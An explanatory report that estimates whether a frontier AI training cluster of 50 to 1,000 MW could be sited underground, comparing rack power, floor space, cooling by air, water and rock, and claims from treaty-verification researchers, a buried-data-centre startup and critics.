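# Whether a Frontier-Scale AI Training Run Could Physically Fit Underground

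## The training cluster that would have to fit

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together on a training run, the computation that produces a new AI model or substantially improves an existing one. The computers do the arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for AI training, such as data-centre GPUs. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators and draw about as much electricity as a city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat on the site.

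Operators build these clusters on open land, where coolers, transformers and generators can spread out around the data halls. An underground cluster would need the same equipment or substitutes for it, and someone would first have to find or dig the space. Whether that is physically possible depends on heat, rock, power supply, air and time, and the calculation for each starts from the size of the cluster.

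### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, followed by the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures change quickly, and the 6 November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. The 1,246 MW figure is undated but evidently later. The same ranking projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

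They are also estimates of IT load, the power that reaches the computers and their network. Facility power, all the electricity a site draws, is higher because it includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT load is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 20% more power than its IT load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. These are ratios of peak capacity, which run a little above the yearly averages that operators usually publish because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. At Epoch's two PUE values, Colossus 2 would need a supply of roughly 1,500 to 1,750 MW.

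Average power draw at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and one site may divide its accelerators among many jobs. The cooling and power supply must still be able to handle the full load.

Three reference sizes, all stated as facility power, cover the relevant range. The largest is 1,000 MW, which at a PUE of 1.2 leaves an IT load of 833 MW, almost exactly that of Abilene today. The middle size, 200 MW, is somewhat more than one of Abilene's buildings, which Epoch puts at 147 MW each. The smallest, 50 MW, is low by current standards, but Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives a reported figure of only 30 MW for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

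### From one rack to six thousand

A current cluster is built from racks, steel cabinets whose contents work almost as one computer. Each rack in NVIDIA's DGX GB200 system, according to the manual page *Hardware*, holds 18 compute trays with four accelerators and two ordinary processors each, nine switch trays that connect the 72 accelerators, and shelves of power supplies. A metal bus bar carries direct current to the trays, and pipes called manifolds carry coolant to and from them.

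Manufacturers give slightly different power figures for such a rack. For the GB200 version, NVIDIA gives about 120 kW and Supermicro 125 to 135 kW; for the newer GB300, Lenovo gives 135 kW and HPE 132 kW. HPE's figure is a fair middle value, but it is nominal. Peaks reach about 155 kW, and HPE advises customers to size the power feeds for 192 kW. If every rack in a cluster peaked at once, the IT load would rise by a sixth.

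HPE's rack is 600 mm wide, 1,068 mm deep and just under 2.5 m tall, and it weighs 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) when full. At 132 kW per rack, 833 MW would power about 6,300 racks holding some 450,000 accelerators. The racks would weigh 9,400 tonnes in total. Without aisles, they would cover about 4,000 square metres, well under the area of a football pitch.

That count leaves no power for separate network and storage equipment. Epoch puts the whole IT load at 1.14 times the draw of the AI servers alone, which reduces the count from 6,300 racks to about 5,500, holding about 400,000 accelerators. This doesn't free up floor space, because the other equipment needs cabinets too, possibly many of them. GIGABYTE's product page *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a block of 576 next-generation accelerators with eight compute racks and twelve management racks. At that ratio, 5,500 compute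 racks would need more than 8,000 management racks. A very large cluster could presumably share some of these, but counting only compute racks would still understate the space needed.

| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load at a PUE of 1.2 | 833 MW | 167 MW | 42 MW |
| Racks of 132 kW, if they take the whole IT load | 6,300 | 1,260 | 320 |
| Accelerators in those racks | 450,000 | 91,000 | 23,000 |
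| Racks after Epoch's allowance for other IT equipment | 5,500 | 1,110 | 280 |
| Weight of the racks in the second row | 9,400 t | 1,900 t | 470 t |
| Floor directly under them | 4,000 m² | 810 m² | 200 m² |
| Coolant flow through them, supplied at 25 °C | 6.2 m³/s | 1.2 m³/s | 0.3 m³/s |
| Coolant flow through them, supplied at 45 °C | 18.6 m³/s | 3.7 m³/s | 0.9 m³/s |

The coolant figures come from Lenovo's product guide. These racks use direct liquid cooling, in which liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. According to NVIDIA, air alone would have to be below freezing or blow at near-gale speed to cool a 120 kW rack. Lenovo specifies 59 litres a minute per rack if the coolant arrives at 25 °C and 177 litres if it arrives at 45 °C. With about 120 kW going into the liquid, the coolant leaves the rack at roughly 55 °C in both cases, so coolant that arrives warmer can absorb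 less heat per litre and more of it has to flow. Warmer coolant is easier to cool again afterwards, but it requires larger pipes and pumps. The coolant recirculates, so none of this flow has to be fresh water.

Liquid cooling leaves some heat in the air. Lenovo says liquid removes 90% of the heat, and HPE gives 115 kW to liquid and 17 kW to air for the GB200 rack. In the 1,000 MW case, that leaves between 83 and 107 MW of heat in the air of the halls, as much as a fairly large data centre produces. Newer designs may capture most of this remaining heat, since NVIDIA advertises its latest racks as 100% liquid-cooled with coolant at 45 °C.

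Racks are also becoming denser. Techzine, a trade publication, reports that 150 kW racks are already in use. Figures of 190 to 230 kW circulate for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, but Spheron, a cloud vendor, traces them to a single analyst and notes that NVIDIA has published no figure. Kyber, the rack NVIDIA plans for 2027, should draw 600 kW according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia wants to kill off AC power in AI data centres* (2025), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* describes plans for 1 MW racks. An IT load of 833 MW would fill about 5,600 racks at 150 kW, 1,400 at 600 kW and 830 at 1 MW. If each rack kept its present footprint, the floor area they cover would shrink from 4,000 square metres to about 900 and then to 530.

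Denser racks would save computer floor, but the site as a whole would shrink far less because that floor is not the largest part of the site. The site would still need transformers, pipes and coolers for 833 MW of computing. Some equipment would only move to nearby racks. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* shows power racks standing beside the rows of accelerators in halls that run on 800-volt direct current.

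### What must stand close together

Distance matters much more inside the rack than outside it. The 72 accelerators exchange data through a backplane of copper cables, their fastest link, which in Lenovo's version doesn't extend beyond the cabinet. Low-voltage power can't travel far either. Delivering 1 MW at the 54 volts now common inside racks would take a 200 kg copper bar, according to NVIDIA figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Coolant distribution units, the heat exchangers between the clean liquid in the racks and the building's water circuit, stand in the same row as the racks. One HPE model handles 1.3 MW and serves at most eight racks, so the 1,000 MW case needs nearly 800 of them.

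The constraints are looser between racks than within them, and the computing does not require one enormous room. Short connections do help, because all the accelerators in a training run must keep exchanging their results. TeraWulf, an American data-centre company, has therefore made its AI halls squarer than its old Bitcoin halls. But the halls can be small. Facilities Dive describes a design from Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, for a hall with up to 1,152 accelerators in 16 racks. According to Bye, buildings up to about 20 miles apart can form a single cluster.

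The remaining equipment stands outside the halls at nearly every modern AI site. Epoch's inventory includes cooling units around the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation whose transformers lower the grid's high voltage. Cables and pipes connect all of it to the halls, so it could stand some distance away, though this would require longer runs and more pumping. Sites used to have enough backup generation to cover their full peak draw, as a rule, but Epoch finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, which would ease an underground design considerably. Batteries supply power for the seconds before generators start; a 7.5 MW design in TechTarget's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters* (2026) has four battery-backed supply units, one more than it needs. Capacitors in NVIDIA's newest racks smooth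 the steep swings in load as accelerators start and stop work.

### Lake Mariner, a surface comparison

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, on the shore of Lake Ontario, shows how much space this equipment takes up on open ground. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre dive* gives it a final capacity of 750 MW, with 1.3 million square feet (about 121,000 square metres) of data centre in five buildings and around 100,000 accelerators. Two independent 345 kV connections supply the power. The site will have 175 dry coolers outside, fan-driven units each larger than a double-decker bus, to vent the heat into the air. Each hall's closed cooling loop needs about 350,000 gallons (1,300 cubic metres) of water for its first fill and little after that. Techzine adds that the data centre will cover 180 acres (73 hectares) and that TeraWulf so far has permission for 500 of the 750 MW. Both outlets visited as guests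 of Schneider Electric, which supplies the site.

The reported accelerator count doesn't match the stated capacity of 750 MW. In racks of 132 kW, 100,000 accelerators draw about 183 MW. Network, storage and cooling raise that to perhaps 250 MW, a third of the stated capacity. Techzine also gives the capacity of one of the newest buildings as tens of megawatts, so five of them would total a few hundred megawatts at most. The accelerator count probably refers to the part now under construction, and 750 MW is probably the most the campus could ever draw, although Computer Weekly presents both as final figures.

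Floor area estimates scaled up from Lake Mariner are uncertain because it is unclear how much capacity its 121,000 square metres serve. A 1,000 MW cluster would need about 160,000 square metres if that area serves 750 MW, or about 480,000 if it serves 250 MW. In either case, the compute racks would occupy between 1% and 3% of the floor, with aisles, coolant units, electrical rooms and corridors taking up much of the rest.

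### Why the electricity ends as heat

A training cluster that draws a steady 1,000 MW gives off very nearly 1,000 MW of heat, because the data it sends out carries a negligible amount of energy. Transistors produce heat when they switch, as current flows through a resistance. Transformers and power supplies lose some energy as heat during conversion, and the work of pumps and fans ends as friction in water and air. Batteries only delay the release of heat. More efficient chips would do more arithmetic with the same power, but the cluster would give off just as much heat.

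Putting the cluster underground changes only where that heat is released. The IT equipment produces 833 MW of the 1,000 MW, and all of that has to be removed from underground if the racks are there. Cooling machinery, transformers and similar equipment produce the other 167 MW, and any of that equipment kept on the surface releases its heat there.

### What "underground" can mean

Claims about underground data centres often conflate different kinds of space, which differ most obviously in what holds up the roof. A mined cavern is a large hall that engineers excavate in rock for the purpose. The surrounding rock provides most of the support, usually with help from steel bolts and sprayed concrete. The quality of the rock limits how far the roof can span between the side walls, and builders must leave a thick pillar of rock between neighbouring caverns, but they can choose the depth, shape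 and route of every tunnel.

Reusing a mine may save years of digging. But miners positioned its ceilings, floors, pillars and shafts to get ore, salt or stone out cheaply. Some mines have broad, level, dry galleries that would hold a row of racks with little modification, while others are narrow, wet or steep.

A buried building is an ordinary concrete structure that workers build in an open pit and then cover with soil. Columns and slabs carry its roof, so it can be as wide as the designer likes, and the rock's strength hardly matters. It is also shallow, and building one is much more like building a surface data centre than a cavern.

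Evidence from one kind of underground site does not transfer easily to another. A few megawatts of servers in an old limestone mine are little evidence of the cost or stability of a new cavern in granite, and a buried hall of any size is no evidence of how wide a roof the rock can hold. People also call a site underground when only the racks are below ground and the coolers, substation and generators stand in the open above them.

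## Who thinks it can be done and who doubts it

Few people have written about putting a large AI cluster underground, and most of them have different sizes and kinds of space in mind. Researchers who study AI treaties think a state might run between 100 and 200 MW of computing in a mine or an excavated cavity. An American company says it can bury a gigawatt, though apparently under a mound of earth and not in rock. Critics call underground sites unproven or impractical, mainly because of heat, air, power supply and cost, but they do not argue that such sites are physically impossible.

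### The case for about 100,000 H100-equivalents

The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022 that researchers also use as a unit of computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can do as much arithmetic as 100,000 of those chips, whatever hardware it contains. This size is of interest because of proposed international agreements to limit AI development, which would fail if a state could train a large model at an undeclared site. Whether a state could do this also matters without a treaty. The treaty literature cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for the point that deterrence between rivals depends on finding each other's computers.

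The most detailed engineering in this literature is for data centers on the sea floor. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a frontier model in sealed underwater capsules. They start from 100,000 H100s, which alone draw about 70 MW. The rest of the servers and the network switches bring the total to about 150 MW, and they take 200 MW as a plausible upper figure because a future cluster may use newer, denser chips. The upper figure isn't quite comparable, because newer chips also do more arithmetic, so 100,000 of them would amount to well over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

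Other estimates for the same amount of computing are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 10 MW for 10,000, or 100 MW for 100,000. The claim therefore concerns a site at or below the middle reference size of 200 MW, and the power it needs should fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, which would halve the power needed for a fixed amount of computing in about a year and a half.

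Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW per capsule for the undersea version, which would therefore need 75 to 100 capsules. No independently verified underwater site has reached 2 MW in one capsule. Microsoft's Project Natick, the best-documented trial, drew 240 kW. Teague and colleagues still consider power and cooling manageable, since submarine cables already carry loads of around a gigawatt and cold seawater surrounds the capsules.

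Teague and colleagues consider the network a harder problem. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres and the optical links at the next level about 50 metres, so the racks have to stand close together in a precise layout. A published design for 8,192 accelerators needs 292 switches. They think a state with enough money could build such a network under water, but they doubt that the state could keep it running.

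### Repairs and the Llama 3 record

Technicians at large clusters often have to unplug and reseat the optical transceivers that connect cables to switches, clean dust off fibres and replace failed links. In a sealed capsule, nobody can do this until a ship lifts the whole unit out of the water.

Teague and colleagues cite the record Meta published for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, to show how often things go wrong. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On the same assumption, the 50 MW reference case would have one about every two hours, the 200 MW case one every 33 minutes and the 1,000 MW case one every seven minutes. These figures are rough, because current racks differ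 from Meta's servers and operators have presumably learned since then.

Software can recover from an interruption by moving the work to healthy machines, but the failed machines still need repair. On land a technician can fix the fault within hours. Under water the failed machines stay off, and the losses would add up over a run of several months, so the operator would have to install many spare machines and network links at the start.

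Project Natick offers weak evidence that the maintenance problem is manageable. Fewer than 1% of its 864 servers failed during two years on the seabed off Orkney, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into equipment. However, the capsule held no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues note that a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't prevent optical failures, which they consider arguably the most severe reliability problem. They conclude that only a well-resourced state could overcome the maintenance problem, and that doing so would take a lot of money and time.

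The paper mentions underground sites only briefly, in its abstract and conclusion. Teague and colleagues write that a mine or an excavated cavity would offer "substantially greater ease of hardware maintenance". This is very likely right, since a technician could walk up to a rack in a cavern just as on the surface. The ease of maintenance would depend on the entrance. A lorry could bring a 1.5-tonne rack to the hall through a road tunnel, while a mine with only a shaft would need a hoist large enough to take it.

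The paper contains no engineering for an underground site, though, and its favourable findings on cooling don't carry over. The capsules can shed their heat directly into the surrounding seawater, but a cavern is surrounded by rock, so operators would have to carry the heat out to water or air. Moving the cluster from the sea floor into rock would therefore solve the worst problem that Teague and colleagues found, but make heat removal a problem again.

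### What the other treaty papers add

Scher and Thiergart are fairly confident about power, writing that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several places would be "non-trivial" for a state but "seems feasible". They note that about 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 MW, and that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. The reactors show that a power plant of the right size can be compact, but they are in ships and submarines, where the surrounding ocean can cool them.

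Scher and Thiergart's example is a run divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw only about 6 MW and be about an eighth of the smallest reference size. The example assumes that training methods which tolerate slow links between sites keep improving. Their argument is therefore not for one large cavern, and it doesn't depend on the sites being underground.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, are more cautious about a single site. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they say the larger size would be difficult to hide. They base their upper limit on chip counts. Epoch AI has identified which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.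 This is a loose limit on size, because a million accelerators is more than twice the number in the 1,000 MW reference case.

They use "difficult" to describe escaping detection, not construction, and they list active concealment among the subjects that need more research. The treaty papers show that several careful people think a hidden site of roughly this size is possible. None of the three calculations covers how wide the cavern would need to be or where its heat would go.

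### A gigawatt under a landscaped mound

The largest claim comes from a company called The Renaissance System. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company says its design could support up to 1,000 MW of IT load on 30 acres (12 hectares) without grid electricity or municipal water. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility would need 1,200 MW of power, a fifth more than the largest reference size.

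Channing Blackwell, the engineer behind the design, has worked in construction and engineering for more than 50 years, including early work on the Washington Metro tunnels. His company argues that ordinary data centre buildings become more expensive and harder to permit as they grow, and that a buried one would be quieter, less visible and better protected from storms, drones and electromagnetic pulses. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Engineer Proposes Underground Data Centers Powered by Geothermal Energy* (2026), Blackwell says a buried data centre could cost less than half as much as a conventional one. The company expects savings of more than $100 billion over 30 years, an estimate based on the Virginia market.

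These are all design targets that the company, founded in 2026, has not verified in the field. It hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in early 2027. NBC Palm Springs also describes the data centre as lying beneath a landscaped berm, an artificial bank of earth, with solar panels on top. That sounds like a buried building rather than a mined cavern. If so, the design is not evidence that rock could span a hall of the necessary size.

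The floor area is ambitious but not absurd. Supplying 1,000 MW of compute would take about 7,600 racks at 132 kW each, which would cover 4,900 square metres, about 4% of the 30-acre site. The rest of the equipment needs much more room. If floor area scales with power as it does at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, a 1,200 MW facility would need between 190,000 and 580,000 square metres, depending on how much capacity the present buildings there serve. That is roughly two to five storeys if the building fills the whole site. Builders do dig basements that deep, but rarely over such a large area.

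The energy supply is harder to believe. If solar panels covered all 30 acres, they would produce perhaps 25 to 30 MW at noon and about 5 MW averaged over the year, less than half a percent of what the site would draw. Nearly everything else would have to come from geothermal energy or some other source that the company has not described in the press reports. Those reports don't include the number of wells, the drilling depth or the underground temperature, so an outsider can't check whether the design would supply enough power.

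Heat poses the same difficulty. A facility drawing 1,200 MW on 30 acres would produce about 10 kW of heat per square metre, roughly ten times what the midday sun delivers to the same ground. A lawn could not give off that much heat at a tolerable temperature, so the design would need a large heat sink beyond its own surface. The press reports don't mention one, although the company says the site would operate without municipal water.

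### The objections

HeadTopics' *AI Data Center ใต้ดินไทย* reports that Metangkorn Charoensuk (เมธังกร เจริญสุข), a lecturer at King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang (KMITL) in Bangkok, has raised several of these problems about the American proposal for a 1,000 MW underground site. He points out that leaving the grid does not remove the need for energy, and the article includes calculations of the fuel and storage that 1,200 MW would require. The site would still need excavation, ventilation, entrances, a way to move equipment in and out, and safety systems. He considers heat from the GPUs and servers a major obstacle to designing effective underground cooling.

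His calculations cover energy but not heat, so he doesn't quantify the objection he treats as central. The article also gives the site as 30 rai, a Thai unit of 1,600 square metres, while the company says 30 acres. The real plot would be about two and a half times as large, and so less cramped than the article implies, but the power would be the same. Charoensuk says the promoters have to prove the design's performance, safety and savings through detailed design, testing and actual operation, though he doesn't say it must fail. His demand is reasonable, since the company has built nothing yet.

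*There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground* (Fadilpasic, 2026), published on the technology site BGR, makes a more general critique. Fadilpasic considers air quality the biggest challenge, because an underground site needs expensive ventilation and humidity control to match the conditions a surface building gets almost for free. He also cites the cost of drilling, insulation, waterproofing and a shell strong enough to carry the soil, and notes that expansion would require more drilling or blasting. He concludes that underground construction is far more feasible than data centres in orbit but still too tricky for companies to consider seriously.

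Fadilpasic gives no figures for any of this, and some of his points apply to only one kind of site. Only a buried building needs a shell that can carry soil, and blasting applies only to a cavern in rock. His main objection is also weaker for an AI cluster than for an ordinary data centre, because liquid removes most of the heat from current AI racks, although the heat left in the air is still considerable at the largest reference size. His argument is mainly about cost. A company that can buy a field has little reason to pay for a cavern, but a government afraid of attack might accept the extra cost, and Fadilpasic mentions that the United Arab Emirates has considered burying some data centres because of the danger from Iran.

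He makes an exception for existing mines. He says that a few American data centres run well in abandoned ones, with low building costs and sometimes nearly ideal temperature and humidity. But few mines are close to a power source and already have the connections they need. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* lists similar drawbacks: suitable mines and bunkers may be unavailable or remote, the power grid may be far away, humidity needs careful control, and room for expansion is limited. A mine that works well for a few megawatts of servers can have all of these problems at 200 MW.

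According to Digital Engineering 24/7, the consulting firm Arup completed a feasibility study of purpose-built caves for data centres in Hong Kong, where flat land is scarce, and planners were considering several areas. The expected benefits were a steady, cool temperature, better security and possibly lower energy use. The obstacles included bringing in power and fresh air and venting diesel fumes. These overlap with Fadilpasic's complaints about air, which suggests that people who study real caverns take the same problems seriously but don't see them as reasons to stop.

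### What already runs underground, and what is only planned

Firms with a commercial interest in underground data centres make the general case for them. Reele, a representative of Schneider Electric, argues in Fierce Network's *data centers are ugly why not bury them all* that burying data centres would leave land free for farming and allow buildings above to reuse the heat. Amberg Engineering, which designs tunnels and other underground works, also presents building underground as a way to save scarce land near cities. Both firms can point to existing underground data centres, which Fierce Network says are mostly in unused parts of mines, including some active mines.

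The power draw of data centers already operating in mines would be the best available check on the larger claims, but hardly anyone in the dispute uses it. Teague and colleagues compare undersea sites with underground ones without naming an underground example. Fadilpasic praises the American mines but doesn't say how much power they draw. The operating mines therefore show that servers can run underground, but not whether any site has come near even the 50 MW reference size.

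Only a figure for the capacity installed today would be useful, because announced capacity can be many times larger. China's partly submerged data centre off Shanghai, for instance, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is meant to reach 24 MW.

The largest underground project with a named location is a plan for the Siberian city of Omsk. CNews' *В России спроектирован первый подземный ЦОД* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a deeply buried data centre for 4,200 high-density AI racks beneath a 160-metre office tower. The developer, MeGa Plast, has finished a pre-investment design but has built nothing. CNews calls the structure "monolithic", which usually means poured concrete in Russian construction, so this too is probably a buried building.

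The 100 MW in headlines about the Omsk project is its heat-recovery capacity, not its computing power. *В России спроектировали подземный дата-центр на 100 МВт рекуперации* (2026) describes a system that would recover heat from the servers for a hotel, offices and a water park. If those 100 MW were all the heat from the 4,200 racks, each rack would draw only about 24 kW, less than a fifth of what a current AI rack draws. If each rack drew 132 kW, the total would be about 550 MW, and more than four fifths of the heat would have to be removed another way.

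The budget makes the plan look less like a finished design for a frontier cluster. The developer expects to spend 15.58 billion roubles, or about 3.7 million roubles (tens of thousands of dollars) per rack. That is far too little to buy current AI racks, so the budget almost certainly excludes the computers. The tower also probably couldn't use all the heat. It would need 10 MW on a cold day, assuming a generous 100,000 square metres of floor and 100 watts of heating per square metre, and much less in summer.

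Other Russian plans have a military cause. In October 2026 drones attacked three data centres of the internet company Yandex, with capacities of 12, 63 and 40 MW. CNews reports that the telecoms company Rostelecom is now discussing buried backup sites with the mining company Nornickel, to restore digital services if the main sites are damaged. A backup site needs reliable storage and connections more than hundreds of megawatts of accelerators, so even a successful one would be little evidence that a large training run could fit underground.

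### Where the views part

Nobody has challenged the judgement that people can repair computers more easily in a cavern than on the sea floor. On most of the points in dispute, one or both sides have not done the calculation.

- Heat. Teague and colleagues could treat cooling as solved because their capsules sit in the sea. Charoensuk considers it a major obstacle underground, and The Renaissance System has not publicly named a heat sink for its gigawatt.
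- The space itself. The treaty researchers refer to mines and excavated cavities, while the gigawatt design is apparently a covered building. No one on either side has worked out the spans, pillars and floor area of a cavern system for hundreds of megawatts.
- Power. Scher and Thiergart believe a state could arrange hundreds of megawatts, and Blackwell believes a site could do without the grid. Charoensuk doubts that leaving the grid makes the energy problem any smaller, and Fadilpasic sees a shortage of mines with good connections.
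- Air. Fadilpasic puts ventilation and humidity first. The supporters barely discuss them, perhaps because they assume liquid cooling.
- Construction. The critics say that digging makes a site expensive and slow to expand. Neither they nor the supporters estimate how many months the excavation would take.
- The number of sites. Scher and Thiergart's case rests on many small sites sharing one run, whereas the Renaissance design puts everything in one place. Evidence for 20 sites of 6 MW does not show that anyone could cool a single one of 1,000 MW.

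## Getting the heat out of the rock

Charoensuk's main objection was heat, and simple physics is enough to test it. The heat has to leave the caverns and go somewhere outside that can absorb it. Water can carry it out fairly easily, but air almost certainly can't, at least for the largest clusters. Finding somewhere for the heat to go depends much more on the site.

### Air or water

A moving fluid carries away heat according to a simple formula:

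heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a material by one degree Celsius. Engineers give temperature differences in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg and absorbs about 18 kJ when it warms by 15 K. To remove 1,000 MW of heat, fans would have to move about 55,000 cubic metres of air per second. At 10 m/s, that flow needs about 5,500 square metres of airway, or roughly 70 road tunnels of 80 square metres each for intake and another 70 for exhaust. Faster air would fit through smaller tunnels, but pressure loss rises with roughly the square of the speed. Even if the whole circuit lost only 1 kPa, the fans would use 55 MW before counting their own inefficiency.

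A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 MJ when it warms by 10 K, some 2,300 times as much as the cubic metre of air. A flow of 24 cubic metres a second is therefore enough to remove 1,000 MW. At 3 m/s, that flow needs a pipe 3.2 m across, with a cross-section of 8 square metres, and a second pipe of the same size for the return. Both pipes would fit in one large tunnel.

In the 200 MW case, removing the heat would take 1,100 square metres of airway in each direction, or a water pipe 1.4 m across. For 50 MW, it would take about 280 square metres of airway each way, or a pipe 0.7 m across. The airway would be the size of three or four road tunnels in each direction, which a determined builder could dig.

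Heat is a valid objection to an air-cooled gigawatt facility, but mostly not to a water-cooled one. Current AI racks put about 90% of their heat into liquid. Air coolers in the halls can transfer the rest to the same water, so it doesn't have to leave as warm air. These flows assume that the full 1,000 MW of heat is released underground. If the transformers and cooling machinery are on the surface, only about 833 MW is released underground, and the pipes can be a sixth smaller in cross-section.

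### How much heat the rock can absorb

People who favour underground data centres often mention the cool, steady temperature of rock. A cavern does stay cool while it is empty. Once the computers are running, the walls warm up, and the question is how quickly the rock behind them can draw the heat away. For a wall that suddenly becomes warmer and stays at that temperature, the heat flowing into each square metre is

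flux = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

Here k is the rock's thermal conductivity, ΔT is how much the wall has warmed, t is the time since it warmed, and α is the thermal diffusivity, which is conductivity divided by heat capacity per cubic metre. Granite has a conductivity of about 3 W per metre per kelvin. *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs* (Winick, Kitz and Adams, 2025) gives typical rock a heat capacity of 2,650 kJ per cubic metre per kelvin, so α is about 1.1 millionths of a square metre per second.

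With a wall 20 K warmer than the rock behind it, heat flows into the rock at about 530 W per square metre after an hour and 108 W after a day. The rate falls to just under 11 W after 100 days and less than 6 W after a year. A one-day test in a cool cavern would therefore overstate the rock's performance over a 100-day run by a factor of ten.

At 11 W per square metre, 1,000 MW would need about 92 square kilometres of wall, or about 100 in slightly less conductive granite. A tunnel with a 60 m perimeter would have to be about 1,500 km long. The idea remains impractical under more favourable assumptions. If the heat load is constant and the wall reaches a 20 K rise only on the hundredth day, the area falls to about 59 square kilometres. Letting the wall warm by 40 K would halve the area in either case, but the coolant or air in the halls would have to be hot enough to keep the wall at that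 temperature.

The rock has plenty of heat capacity. A cube of granite about 550 m on each side would warm by only 20 K if it absorbed 1,000 MW for 100 days. But in that time the heat would spread only a few metres from the wall. Boreholes would bring the heat closer to fresh rock. In the same granite, with a 20 K rise, a single borehole 15 cm across could shed about 90 W per metre of its length after 100 days. Removing 1,000 MW would therefore take about 11,000 km of drilling, and more in practice because neighbouring holes warm each other. Removing 50 MW would still take 550 km.

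The claim about cool rock is much better founded for the small data centres already operating in mines. A wide, shallow mine with a square kilometre each of floor and roof could absorb about 22 MW after 100 days if all of that surface warmed by 20 K, and still nearly 4 MW after ten years. An operator with a few megawatts of servers in a mine that large could correctly report that the rock helps a great deal, but that experience would be almost no guide to cooling 200 MW.

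Depth also makes cooling harder. Rock near the surface stays close to the local average air temperature, but in ordinary crust it warms by about 25 to 30 K per kilometre of depth. A cavern deep enough for very strong protection could have walls at 35 or 40 °C before the computers added any heat.

A large underground reservoir avoids the conduction problem because pumps can circulate the water, but the water can absorb only a limited amount of heat. A million cubic metres of water that warms by 20 K absorbs 84 TJ, which is 23 hours of heat from the 1,000 MW case. To run for 100 days on stored water alone, the site would need more than 100 million cubic metres. If builders had to excavate that space, it would be far larger than the caverns for the computers.

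| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air flow, warmed by 15 K | 55,000 m³/s | 11,000 m³/s | 2,800 m³/s |
| Airway in each direction at 10 m/s | 5,500 m² | 1,100 m² | 280 m² |
| Water flow, warmed by 10 K | 24 m³/s | 4.8 m³/s | 1.2 m³/s |
| Conduit in each direction at 3 m/s | 8 m² | 1.6 m² | 0.4 m² |
| Granite wall needed after 100 days, warmed by 20 K | 92 km² | 18 km² | 4.6 km² |
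| Time that a million m³ of water lasts, warmed by 20 K | 23 hours | 4.8 days | 19 days |

### Rivers, seas, aquifers and the open air

The rock won't absorb the heat of a large cluster, so the heat needs another sink. Turning it back into electricity would not help much. Coolant leaves the racks at about 55 °C, and with a sink at 20 °C, thermodynamics limits any engine to converting less than 11% of the heat into work. Buildings can use some of the heat, but mostly in winter.

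A large river is probably the best sink for an inland site. *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7* (Waters, Compton and colleagues, 1999) gives the Yenisei's average flow near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, as 2,760 cubic metres a second and its average temperature as 7 °C. A cluster discharging 1,000 MW of heat would need less than 1% of that flow if the cooling water warmed by 10 K, and would warm the whole river by less than a tenth of a degree.

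In dry months, however, the flow falls well below the average. Before a dam evened out the Yenisei's flow in 1967, the river averaged 491 cubic metres a second in March and once fell to 322. At that lowest flow, the same heat would warm the water by about 0.7 K. In a river of 100 cubic metres a second, the rise would be 2.4 K. Low flow already limits power stations. NS Energy's *Chooz B Nuclear Power Plant* reports that both reactors at the French plant shut down in late August 2020 because the flow of the Meuse had dropped. A training run that lasts several months needs enough cooling at the river's lowest flow during that time, or it has to pause.

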